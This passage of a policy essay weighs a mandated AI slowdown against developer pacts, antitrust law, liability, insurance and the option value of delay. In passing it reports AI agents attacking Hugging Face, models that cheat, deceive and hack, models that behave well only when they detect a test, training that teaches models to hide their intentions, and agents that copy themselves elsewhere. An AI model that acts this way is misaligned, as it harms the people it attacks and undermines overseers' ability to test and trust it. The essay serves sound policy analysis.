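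Evaluators also take up little of a company's time. A practice spreads more easily when it wins recruits without losing customers, whereas a long delay loses customers without winning recruits if a rival launches first. Anthropic's pledge to pause tested whether its example could spread expensive caution, but the company has since dropped the pledge.

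## Whether an agreement among developers could replace a law

If competition keeps developers from slowing down alone, they could agree to slow down together. Such an agreement would cover more companies than Anthropic's decisions about its own models do, but it would bind only those that signed it, and only while they kept their word. A law would bind Meta whether or not Meta agreed. Supporters of a law therefore have to show that it can do something an agreement can't.

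### Why competitors may not agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every business contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court reads the act as forbidding only unreasonable restraints. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering a pact, explains the two tests that courts use. Some agreements among competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

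Suppose the three bakeries in a town agree to bake a third fewer loaves. Bread gets more expensive, and under antitrust law's per se rule the bakers can't defend the agreement by arguing that their ovens were overheating. An agreement among developers to slow AI looks similar, because customers would get better models later than they would under competition. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that if a court saw the agreement as merely a limit on output, even a compelling safety argument would be unlikely to save it.

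An agreement among developers might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a prospective client until the client had chosen an engineer. The government sued because clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners and endanger the public with badly designed bridges and buildings.

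The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the engineers were right about the danger. It reasoned that Congress, in passing the Sherman Act, had assumed that competition produces better goods as well as cheaper ones. A defendant may therefore argue that its agreement helps competition, but not that competition in its industry is harmful. An industry that considers itself an exception should ask Congress to exempt it.

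The argument for a pacing pact is that companies competing on speed neglect safety, and strangers may be harmed as a result. The engineers made a very similar argument and lost. The Court's reasoning didn't depend on the size of the harm, so even if developers argued that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a collapsed bridge, no company would want to rely on a judge making an exception.

Safety agreements that don't limit the pace of development have a better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge. The Supreme Court has accepted that some professional rules can promote competition, and courts usually judge industry safety standards under the rule of reason. Developers could probably agree lawfully to run hacking tests only on sealed networks with live monitoring, as long as each still decided how fast to improve its models. The incidents of summer 2026 also support this rule best.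 On antitrust grounds, an agreement might therefore replace a law on testing, but it would be a very risky way to limit the pace of development.

### Asking for a law together

Rival companies can legally lobby together for a law that would slow them all. The leading case is *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), in which railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint attempts to persuade the government, even when the companies want to harm a competitor. People have a right to petition their government, and if the campaign succeeds, the legislature is restraining trade, not the companies.

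Antitrust law allows Anthropic and OpenAI to jointly ask Congress for a speed limit on AI development. But in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean a better defence for their clients, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se. By the same reasoning, Anthropic and OpenAI may not pressure Congress by agreeing to stop training until it passes a speed limit.

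Encouragement from the White House wouldn't protect them either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and they pointed out that federal officials had known about it. The Court held that officials' approval gave no immunity without authority from Congress. Amodei's September essay asked the government to mediate safety talks between labs "or at least enable" them through a narrow waiver. Under *Socony-Vacuum*, mediation alone would give the labs little protection.

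### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after that essay, four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) in federal court in Northern California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less.

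The plaintiffs object only to collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut," according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements govern its safety. He therefore agrees with Amodei that the danger is serious, but disagrees about who may respond to it.

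The plaintiffs will find it hardest to prove that there was an agreement. A company can praise an essay without promising to follow it, and the one step that Anthropic and OpenAI clearly committed to, admitting outside evaluators, doesn't limit output. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, which is weak evidence because employees signed it and it asked the government to act. It helps them more that Altman wrote, as AP reported, that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". But they would still have to connect any delay to an agreement, and OpenAI can attribute its pauses to its own security failures.

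The known rulings so far are procedural and don't settle whether anyone made an illegal agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself.

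The threat of even a weak antitrust suit may deter companies from signing a pact, because a defendant that loses owes three times the damage. If 20 million subscribers had each lost $10, the defendant would owe $600 million.

### Which safety agreements are least exposed

Antitrust officials of both parties doubt that developers need an exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would keep smaller rivals out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, argued that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety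 and security.

The agreements that carry the least antitrust risk resemble the information sharing described in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. In it, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could generally share technical information about threats. For AI developers, this could mean warning one another about a model's vulnerabilities, a new form of misuse or a defence that works. A Mondaq article treats talks about release dates, training investment and the pace of innovation as much riskier. It advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly, limit exchanges of sensitive business information, and keep making their own decisions. Holland & Knight similarly contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with joint safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable.

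Altman said in September that OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin its safety work. He is right about evaluators, shared warnings and probably testing standards. But his point does not extend to a joint limit on training, which is the part of Amodei's plan that would slow frontier development.

The Justice Department is reportedly considering new guidance, and a company can already ask it to review a proposed agreement. A favourable answer would help, but the company would learn only how the department intends to use its own discretion. Subscribers could still sue, and a judge might find the guidance persuasive but would not have to follow it.

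### Companies that stay out or leave

Even if antitrust law allowed the agreement, Meta could refuse to sign, and Zuckerberg's opposition to a coordinated slowdown suggests it would. The other developers would have no lawful way to make it sign. If they agreed with chipmakers to stop supplying Meta, for example, they would risk an antitrust case over the boycott.

Some smaller developers also say that a slowdown would favor the companies already ahead. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, a research group backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that an industry-wide freeze would hand the market to whoever has the strongest model today. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, said that a privately coordinated slowdown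 would lock in the leaders' advantage.

That objection works only if the slowdown also binds the followers. If the leaders halved their speed and Bellamy's institute continued at the leaders' old pace, it would catch up in a year. The pact would then help a competitor but add little time for safety. The leaders could avoid this by including the followers, but then the slowdown would protect the leaders' position, as Bellamy fears. Legislators would face the same choice, though they at least have to answer to people outside the industry.

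A company can also sign a pact and later leave it. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, and every member of a pact would face the same temptation. Leaving would be more conspicuous than rewriting an internal policy, and the other members could respond by speeding up. But they couldn't expect to win damages for breach, because courts generally won't enforce an illegal contract.

The White House accord of 29 September avoids most of these legal problems because it requires very little. Its four measures are monitoring models' capabilities during training and deployment, an internal verification team, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the process. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile blog post, every company that signed already had all four in some form. The 308-word text, which Trump called "morally binding", uses "should" throughout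 and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties.

The accord doesn't limit the speed of development either. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) praised it because Anthropic and OpenAI "didn't get their slowdown". All six companies could keep every promise in it and still race. The accord is some evidence that developers can agree quickly on auditing, but not that they can agree to slow down. It also says that its measures may later make sense as law, which AI Central reads as a plan to let the largest companies write rules that only they can afford to follow.

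### What embedded evaluators can see

Inspection alone could sustain a pact if each firm would wait once it knew that its rivals were waiting. The main proposal for inspection is to embed evaluators in the firms. Amodei wants them to have offices, access badges and company laptops, and compares them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

Voluntary audits look weak next to bank supervision, because a bank can't turn a supervisor away, while an evaluator under a voluntary commitment sees only what the company agrees to show. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told AP that until companies settle and publish their commitments, such audits remain "company-controlled".

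Companies have already given evaluators less access than they promised, according to one commentator, thezvi. He credits the labs with letting evaluators in, but writes that the evaluators don't have full employee-like access because the companies want to protect their intellectual property and find the arrangement costly and annoying. The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack also had a restricted scope, but it came before the September promise, so it isn't evidence of whether companies have kept that promise.

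Partial access is still useful. Without it, METR could not have estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

How much access an evaluator needs to check an agreement depends on what the developers promise. If they agreed not to start any training run above a set size, the evaluator could check records of how each company used its chips. A promise to keep a new model out of research on its successors would be much harder to check, because thousands of employees might use the model for many purposes. The evaluator would also have to avoid passing one company's plans to another, because doing so could itself create an antitrust problem. Reporting only whether each company had kept its promise would reduce that risk, but outsiders would have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

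A public authority can demand records instead of negotiating for them. AI Central reported that the FTC, which is investigating several developers over their agents' conduct, plans to compel testimony from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR. An evaluator without such powers can resign or complain publicly, but it can't force a company to hand over records.

### The case for a pact

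The most obvious advantage of agreements over laws is speed. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment on evaluators almost at once, and the White House accord followed 17 days after Amodei's essay, while Congress had passed nothing by early December. If the danger is growing over months, as Amodei thinks, a modest promise now could be worth more than a strict law in two years.

A pact is also easier to change than a law. If researchers find a way to train dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, the companies can lower their threshold at the next meeting, whereas lowering the threshold in the FRONTIER Act would require a new act of Congress. And a pact gives no official the power to shut down a laboratory or send its staff to prison. Anyone who fears that a president would use such power against companies he dislikes has a good reason to try a voluntary agreement first.

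But an agreement would also give the companies power. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules for such an important technology under an antitrust waiver. The agreements that companies reached quickly in September also required little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of how quickly companies would agree to a long delay.

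### An exemption under public supervision

Congress could legalize an agreement among developers to slow down without requiring any of them to do so. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported resistance even to limited protection, partly because it might strengthen the largest companies.

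Public supervision could partly answer that objection. An agency would approve the terms in advance, attend the meetings, publish what the companies agreed, and end the antitrust exemption if they used it to fix prices or exclude rivals. One model is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government sponsor agreements among competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust suits if the Attorney General finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to coordinate companies that made and distributed medical supplies.

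An exemption could also let the companies write penalties into their contract. In the two-firm game with L at 100, suppose the firms sign a contract that makes a firm that proceeds alone pay the other 30. Proceeding alone now yields 44 instead of 74, which is less than the 49 from waiting. If its rival proceeds, a firm gets 44 by waiting, including the payment, and only 40 by proceeding too. Both firms therefore wait. The penalty has the same effect as a fine, and both firms would want to sign the contract because they get 49 each instead of 40.

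The possibility of an agreement among developers weakens the argument from competition for a general law, so supporters of such a law need to address it. If all the leading developers want to slow down and fear only one another, Congress could permit them to sign a contract supervised by an agency. This would require a statute, so the agreement would lose much of its advantage in speed, but the companies could later revise its terms with the agency's approval.

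The contract fails if an important developer won't sign. Some companies may refuse because they expect to win the race, and others because they think the danger is too small to justify waiting. Zuckerberg says that Meta can manage its own pace, so Meta has little reason to accept a penalty for exceeding a pace set by others. An exemption would let Anthropic and OpenAI make a binding agreement, but it would take a law to restrict Meta without its consent.

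## Who bears the harm, and whether liability is enough

Even if every leading developer signed a contract to slow down, most of the people at risk from AI would have no part in it. The fourth premise for a general law is that these people would bear much of the harm. Economists call this *external harm* because it falls on people other than those who chose the activity and profit from it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, considers it the main market failure in AI. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he argued that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable models, while most of the risk falls on people "who have no choice in the matter".

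### Why a developer's best pace may be too fast for everyone else

Suppose a finished model has a 1.6% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Each extra month of safety work halves the remaining chance and costs the developer $1.5 billion in lost profit. If the disaster happened, the developer would pay for a quarter of the damage and strangers would bear the rest.

| Month of extra work | Chance of disaster afterwards | Expected damage avoided | Developer's share |
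|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8% | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| Second | 0.4% | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Third | 0.2% | $2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Fourth | 0.1% | $1 billion | $0.25 billion |

Delaying the release by three months is worth the cost when all the damage is counted, but a fourth month is not. The developer stops after one month because it counts only its own share of the damage. It therefore releases the model two months too early, even though it has estimated the danger correctly.

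But delay can also harm outsiders. If each month of waiting also cost the public $3 billion, for example because new medical treatments arrived later, the full cost of a month would be $4.5 billion. Only the first month of delay would then be worthwhile, and the developer's choice would be the right one for everybody. The premise therefore requires that the extra speed harms outsiders more than it benefits them. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks the benefits could be large. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that a general-purpose technology is especially likely to help people who never pay its maker.

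### Shavell's four considerations

Courts could in principle close the gap without a limit on speed. If the developer expected to pay for all the damage, it would wait three months voluntarily. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when lawsuits after an accident control risk better than safety rules set beforehand. He identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

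#### Who knows the risk

Lawsuits have an advantage over regulation when a firm understands its risks better than any official, because the firm can then choose the cheapest effective precautions. AI developers know far more about their models than the government does. Weil adds that a jury has better information than a regulator because it judges a specific failure that has already happened.

Liability also gives a firm a reason not to look for problems, since its own safety team's warnings could help a plaintiff win. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying in AI, where society relies on developers to discover the risks. He suggests extra damages for firms that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but doubts this would be enough. Anthropic did search its records in July and publish the break-ins it found. That is encouraging, though the damage was small enough that the company risked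 little by admitting it.

#### Whether the firm could pay

A firm worth $1 trillion that runs a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage creates an expected harm of $500 billion (1% of $50 trillion). But the firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion). It would therefore refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that removed the whole risk, although the precaution would be worth 25 times its price to the world.

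The firm's owners have even more protection. Under *limited liability*, shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. An October opinion piece in Common Dreams calls this a privilege that the state grants on the assumption that insurance, regulation or compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. That assumption doesn't hold for a catastrophe on this scale.

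Once a firm faces bankruptcy, further harm costs it nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion of damage, while the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Even if the developer must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was, it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. A firm that has already caused a disaster and is awaiting trial may be more dangerous still, because racing ahead could be its only chance of earning enough to survive.

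Insurance doesn't currently fill the gap. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, estimates that the most cover any company can buy is about $20 billion, or 0.04% of the damage in the example. He also says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

The leading developers can pay for smaller disasters. In 2025 Trout thought that a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt Anthropic, which he then valued at about $60 billion, but a company worth more than $1 trillion could survive it. He also doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. He guesses that Altman and Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to the race for customers and to founders' overconfidence.

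How much the gap matters depends on the size of the harms. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. If most of it came instead from accidents costing a few billion dollars, ordinary compensation could deter large developers fairly well.

#### Whether anyone would sue

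A victim has to find out who caused the harm and then prove it. Even OpenAI was slow to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and a company that kept quiet in such a case might never face a lawsuit. If a firm expects to escape half the claims against it, it will count only half the damage when it decides how careful to be.

Lawsuits would not address some of the harm from a race. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it, and OpenAI, hurrying to stay ahead, releases a system that hurts people. The victims could sue OpenAI, but no court would plausibly hold Meta responsible. The worst catastrophes might also leave no working courts.

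#### What each system costs

Lawsuits cost little until something goes wrong, while an agency must be funded every year, so liability is usually cheaper for accidents that are rare and small. But an agency would have few frontier developers to watch, which limits its costs, and trials about AI would be expensive. Ramakrishnan expects injured people to struggle to find expert witnesses, because many specialists outside the companies used to work there or depend on them for access to models. Administrative cost is probably the least important of the four considerations here, because the possible losses are so large.

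Shavell concluded that liability suits the typical accident, and that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints as well. AI can cause both kinds of harm. A chatbot that gives one patient a wrong diagnosis resembles a typical accident, while an AI-assisted pandemic would be a public-health disaster. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that it is generally best to use liability and regulation together, because regulators know too little and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay.

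### The case for relying on liability

Zuckerberg's argument that customers and existing law already push developers towards safety has some support. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which litigation deterred companies more through damage to their reputations than through the money they had to pay. But the $1 trillion in the example already includes the value of the firm's reputation with its customers, so fear of losing them doesn't raise the $10 billion ceiling on the firm's expected loss.

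Most American accident claims depend on *negligence*, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because courts ask what a reasonable company would have done. For example, if most developers tested hacking agents only on sealed networks, one that didn't would find its choice hard to defend.

Weil prefers *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. He argues that negligence law requires only established precautions, so it gives nobody a reason to invent better ones. Courts deciding negligence cases also rarely consider whether someone should have engaged in a risky activity at all. For example, a truck driver who takes a much longer route because it is prettier puts more pedestrians in danger, but few courts would call the detour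 negligent.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court could find the release of a dangerous model negligent in itself. He also fears that strict liability would make developers withhold useful abilities, such as medical diagnosis, because they would pay for every mistake but receive only part of the benefit. He thinks negligence works better when a firm could not pay for all the harm it caused. Suppose the $1 trillion firm can halve its 1% risk by spending $8 billion. Under strict liability, this reduces its expected loss by only $5 billion, so the firm would not spend the money. But if a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, taking it removes the firm's whole $10 billion expected loss, so the firm would spend the $8 billion.

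Weil proposes dealing with harm that nobody could pay for by charging the developer earlier, after a smaller accident. He imagines an AI system that tricks 100 people into joining a risky drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million. If the court finds that deploying such a deceptive system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion, it would add $2 billion in *punitive damages*, which go beyond compensation. That is $20 million for each victim.

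The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of warning this scheme depends on, because the agents' conduct was alarming but the damage was limited. The rarer such warnings are, the larger the award has to be. If only one in ten such systems caused a small accident first, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer's expected loss to be $2 billion. On the same assumption, the firm that imposes $500 billion of expected harm would owe $5 trillion and go bankrupt anyway. Weil admits that the scheme works badly if small accidents are unlikely to come before large ones. American courts also normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they are reluctant to award many times the compensation. In his example, punitive damages would be more than 200 times the compensation. He thinks legislatures could change those rules.

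A duty to buy insurance would make developers pay before any accident. Weil would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, and a developer without enough insurance or capital of its own could not deploy the model. Trout suggests a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, that would insure against catastrophes and set minimum safety measures. Unlike those developers, the insurer would not have to choose between safety research and a faster product launch. Trout's employer could profit from such a duty, though by his own figures private insurers could absorb little of a very large loss.

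The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by capping operators' liability and requiring insurance up to the cap, which left the public to bear any losses above it. Weil rejects that model for AI because he wants developers to bear the risk of the largest losses. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes a different way to reduce liability, in which developers who voluntarily seek certification from government-authorised private bodies would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse.

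Ramakrishnan no longer thinks lawsuits are enough. In 2024 he called tort law, which governs such lawsuits, the best way to regulate AI and thought detailed rules might be premature. He now wants independent parties to have the legal power to check developers' safety work before harm occurs, because dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge.

### Risk without consent

Even if a developer could pay for every loss it might cause, some people would still object that it had no right to risk their lives. The opinion piece in Common Dreams objects that the public bears the catastrophic risk "without ever having been asked".

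In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. This *harm principle* covers the risk of harm as well as harm already done, but it leaves people free to accept risks to themselves. It therefore applies to a developer that endangers strangers, but not to one that endangers only willing investors. Mill added that harm to others does not always justify interference. For example, he would not stop a shopkeeper from ruining a rival by selling better goods.

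A utilitarian would allow a risk whenever the total expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. For example, an AI project might expose everyone to a 1% chance of death but also cure diseases, cutting a 75-year-old's chance of dying within ten years by 10 percentage points and a healthy 20-year-old's by 0.2 points. If there are enough old people, the project prevents more deaths than it causes, but the 20-year-old's risk of death rises by 0.8 points on net, which gives them a fair complaint.

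Some philosophers take that complaint seriously without forbidding all risk. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), judges a risky policy by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. On his view, a gamble that improves everyone's prospects is much easier to justify than one that sacrifices the young for the old. On a stricter view, even a good gamble needs permission, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient who would benefit.

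That view can't apply to every risk, because nobody could drive if everyone put at risk had a veto. Road crashes kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year, about one in 8,500, and no driver asks pedestrians for permission. Robert Nozick, who defended strong individual rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), saw that such rights don't tell us how low the probability of harm must be for an action to be permissible. Sven Ove Hansson, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), suggested that people have a right not to face risks from others unless the risk is part of a fair social system that works to their advantage. Driving roughly meets that condition, because most people use the roads and obey the same rules.

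Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, discusses the legal scholar George Fletcher's idea that people should be strictly liable when they impose far more risk on others than those others impose on them. Drivers endanger one another to a similar degree, but a few AI developers may endanger billions of people who pose no comparable danger to them. Still, unequal risk alone is not enough to justify a ban. Someone who never flies bears a small risk that an aircraft will crash into their house, and few would ban aviation for that reason.

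AI differs more clearly in the size of the possible loss. A 1% chance of death is about 85 times the yearly risk on American roads. Road deaths also happen separately, and the survivors can change the rules. An AI catastrophe could kill a large part of humanity at once and leave little chance to learn from it. The argument from consent is therefore strong if the danger is anywhere near that large, but weak if frontier AI poses only the ordinary risks of new software.

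Nobody can ask eight billion people individually whether they accept the risk, so a vote in an elected legislature is a rough substitute. If Congress debated the risk openly and decided to let developers continue at full speed, that would answer part of the consent objection without slowing anyone, although Congress can't consent on behalf of people in India or Nigeria. A slowdown would also affect people who never agreed to it, such as a patient who dies waiting for a treatment that the slowdown delayed. The patient's loss still counts, even though many philosophers think it is worse to endanger someone than to fail to rescue them.

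### Taxes, licences and limits on speed

External harm and the lack of consent both support some public control, but they don't by themselves support a slowdown. In the example of the finished model, a tax equal to the harm the developer expects others to bear would make it wait three months. A more careful firm would owe less and could release its model sooner. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) would use liability fully and add a tax only to make up for harm that might never lead to a lawsuit.

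Officials would have to estimate the risk before setting the tax. Weil points out that how much a developer's decision adds to the danger from AI is harder to measure than a tonne of carbon dioxide. Officials could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. For the $1 trillion firm, the tax would be $490 billion if the chance of catastrophe were 1% and $49 billion if it were 0.1%.

A licence would let each developer proceed once it had met a safety standard. A Common Dreams article proposes one for any frontier developer that sells shares to the public. It would require independent tests before deployment and compensation funds, and would include a power to pause training that overrides the company's contracts. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel, so a pause could be very expensive. The article also suggests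 personal liability for managers and directors, which would give them a reason to care about damage beyond what the company could pay.

Under a licence, only firms that failed the standard would have to wait, but if nobody could show that a frontier model was safe, every firm would. Weil comes close to saying that nobody can. He argues that no set of rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability could ensure the safety of arbitrarily capable AI, and he takes this as a reason to make developers pay for the risk. A supporter of a mandated slowdown could use the same claim to argue that everyone should wait until there is a reliable test. The case for the law would then depend on the difficulty of verifying safety as well as on who would bear the harm.

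## What a delay would gain and what it would cost

Making every developer wait for a reliable safety test makes sense only if the wait helps someone build one. Waiting also postpones whatever good the next models would do. Amodei wants a slowdown but takes this drawback seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Supporters of a law therefore have to show that the time gained is worth more than the benefits it delays.

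### The value of finding out first

Suppose a company wants to dam a river and flood a valley. If it waits, it can still build the dam later, but once it floods the valley, nobody can bring the valley back if it turns out to be valuable. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the chance of learning more strengthens the case for waiting in such situations. Economists call the gain from postponing an irreversible choice until more is known *option value*, or *quasi-option value* in Arrow and Fisher's version. According to the OECD, this gain depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

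Suppose that going ahead with a new generation of AI brings a gain of 100 with probability 0.9 and a loss of 500 with probability 0.1. The expected gain is 90 − 50 = 40, so a society that had to decide today should go ahead. But it could wait a year, and every gain or loss would then count for 10% less because it would come later.

If society learns the truth during the year, it goes ahead only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81, about twice as much as going ahead today. If society learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a year later, which is worth only 36. With a chance q of learning the truth, waiting is worth 36 + 45q. This equals 40, the value of going ahead today, when q is about 9%, so waiting is better even with a 90% chance of learning nothing.

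The year of delay could also make the technology safer, even if it revealed nothing new. If safety work cut the chance of the loss from 10% to just under 9.3%, that alone would justify the delay.

These results depend on the probability of the loss. If it were 1% instead of 10%, going ahead today would be worth 94, while waiting a year would be worth only 89, even if the wait were certain to reveal whether the loss would happen. With these gains and losses, a year's wait can be justified only if the risk is above about 2%.

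The information also has to be good enough to change the decision. Suppose the year produces a safety test that 50% of dangerous technologies fail, but 30% of safe ones fail too. A failed test would raise the chance of the loss from 10% to only about 16%. Going ahead would still have a small expected gain, so society would go ahead whatever the result, and the year would have been wasted.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, add that people who ignore what they might learn later always understate the case for waiting, but that acting at once can still be right. Only some AI decisions are irreversible. A developer can usually switch off its own model, but it can't recall one that outsiders have downloaded or an agent that has copied itself elsewhere. Delay can also do permanent harm, for example when a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

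### What developers would do with the time

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can cheat, deceive and hack, so researchers can examine these faults directly. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

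Alignment research probably did need better models, but other useful work didn't. Governments could have used 2023 to train inspectors and write testing rules. However, more than three years after the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI, which suggests that more time alone doesn't get this work done.

Amodei would use the time for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability and testing, according to The Indian Express. Operational excellence means avoiding mistakes in running the company's own systems, such as leaving a connection open in a test that is supposed to be sealed. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, matters because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass every behavioural test.

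The events of 2026 suggest that operational work can produce results quickly. OpenAI reported that during its 11-day pause in September, it found and fixed previously unknown flaws in its restricted systems.

Progress on alignment looks slower. AISI found models cheating in 2026, more than a year after researchers had reported the same behaviour. This is not a fair test of a delay, because developers spent that year building stronger models as well as trying to fix this fault. AISI also found that stronger models didn't cheat more, which suggests that better training can help. But OpenAI's research showed in 2025 that training can also teach a model to hide its intentions, and a company could then wrongly conclude that it had fixed the cheating.

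AI systems now do some safety work, such as repairing security holes and reading the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. An engineer can check a repair by attacking the system again, but someone who asks a model whether another model is honest may have no independent way to check the answer. AI will therefore speed up safety research much more where people can check its results.

No developer has published a good estimate of how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and Amodei's "year or two" is an expert's judgement. Under his waiting rule, even a developer that lost between a sixth and a quarter of each year, as in the earlier example, would take four to six years to fall a year behind its old schedule. Amodei fears far more dangerous agents within 6 to 12 months, and the rule would gain only one to three months in that time. The limits in the rest of his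 outline would have to provide most of the extra year.

### Whether safety research needs better models

One objection to any slowdown is that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so a law that delays those models would also delay safety research.

Suppose that a dangerous model is 12 months away, and that a better AI research assistant will arrive in 6 months and make safety work 50% faster. Without a slowdown, researchers do 6 months of work before the assistant arrives and the equivalent of 9 months after, for a total of 15. If a law halves the pace of development, the assistant arrives after 12 months and the dangerous model after 24. Researchers then do the equivalent of 12 + 18 = 30 months of work before the dangerous model arrives, twice as much as without the law, even though the assistant comes later.

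The objection is stronger when it concerns the timing of a complete pause. In the same example, a 12-month pause that starts now gives researchers a total of 27 months' worth of work, while one that starts when the assistant arrives gives them 33. The later pause is better if the assistant is safe to use and the government can still impose a pause at that point.

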